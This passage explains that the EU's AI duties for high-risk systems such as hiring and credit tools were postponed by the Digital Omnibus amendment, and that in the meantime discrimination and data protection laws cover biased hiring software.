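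The duties are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, Europeans who suspect a hiring program of bias must rely mainly on older laws on indirect discrimination and data protection. Those laws prohibit much of the same harm but do not require a developer to test a hiring program for bias before selling it.
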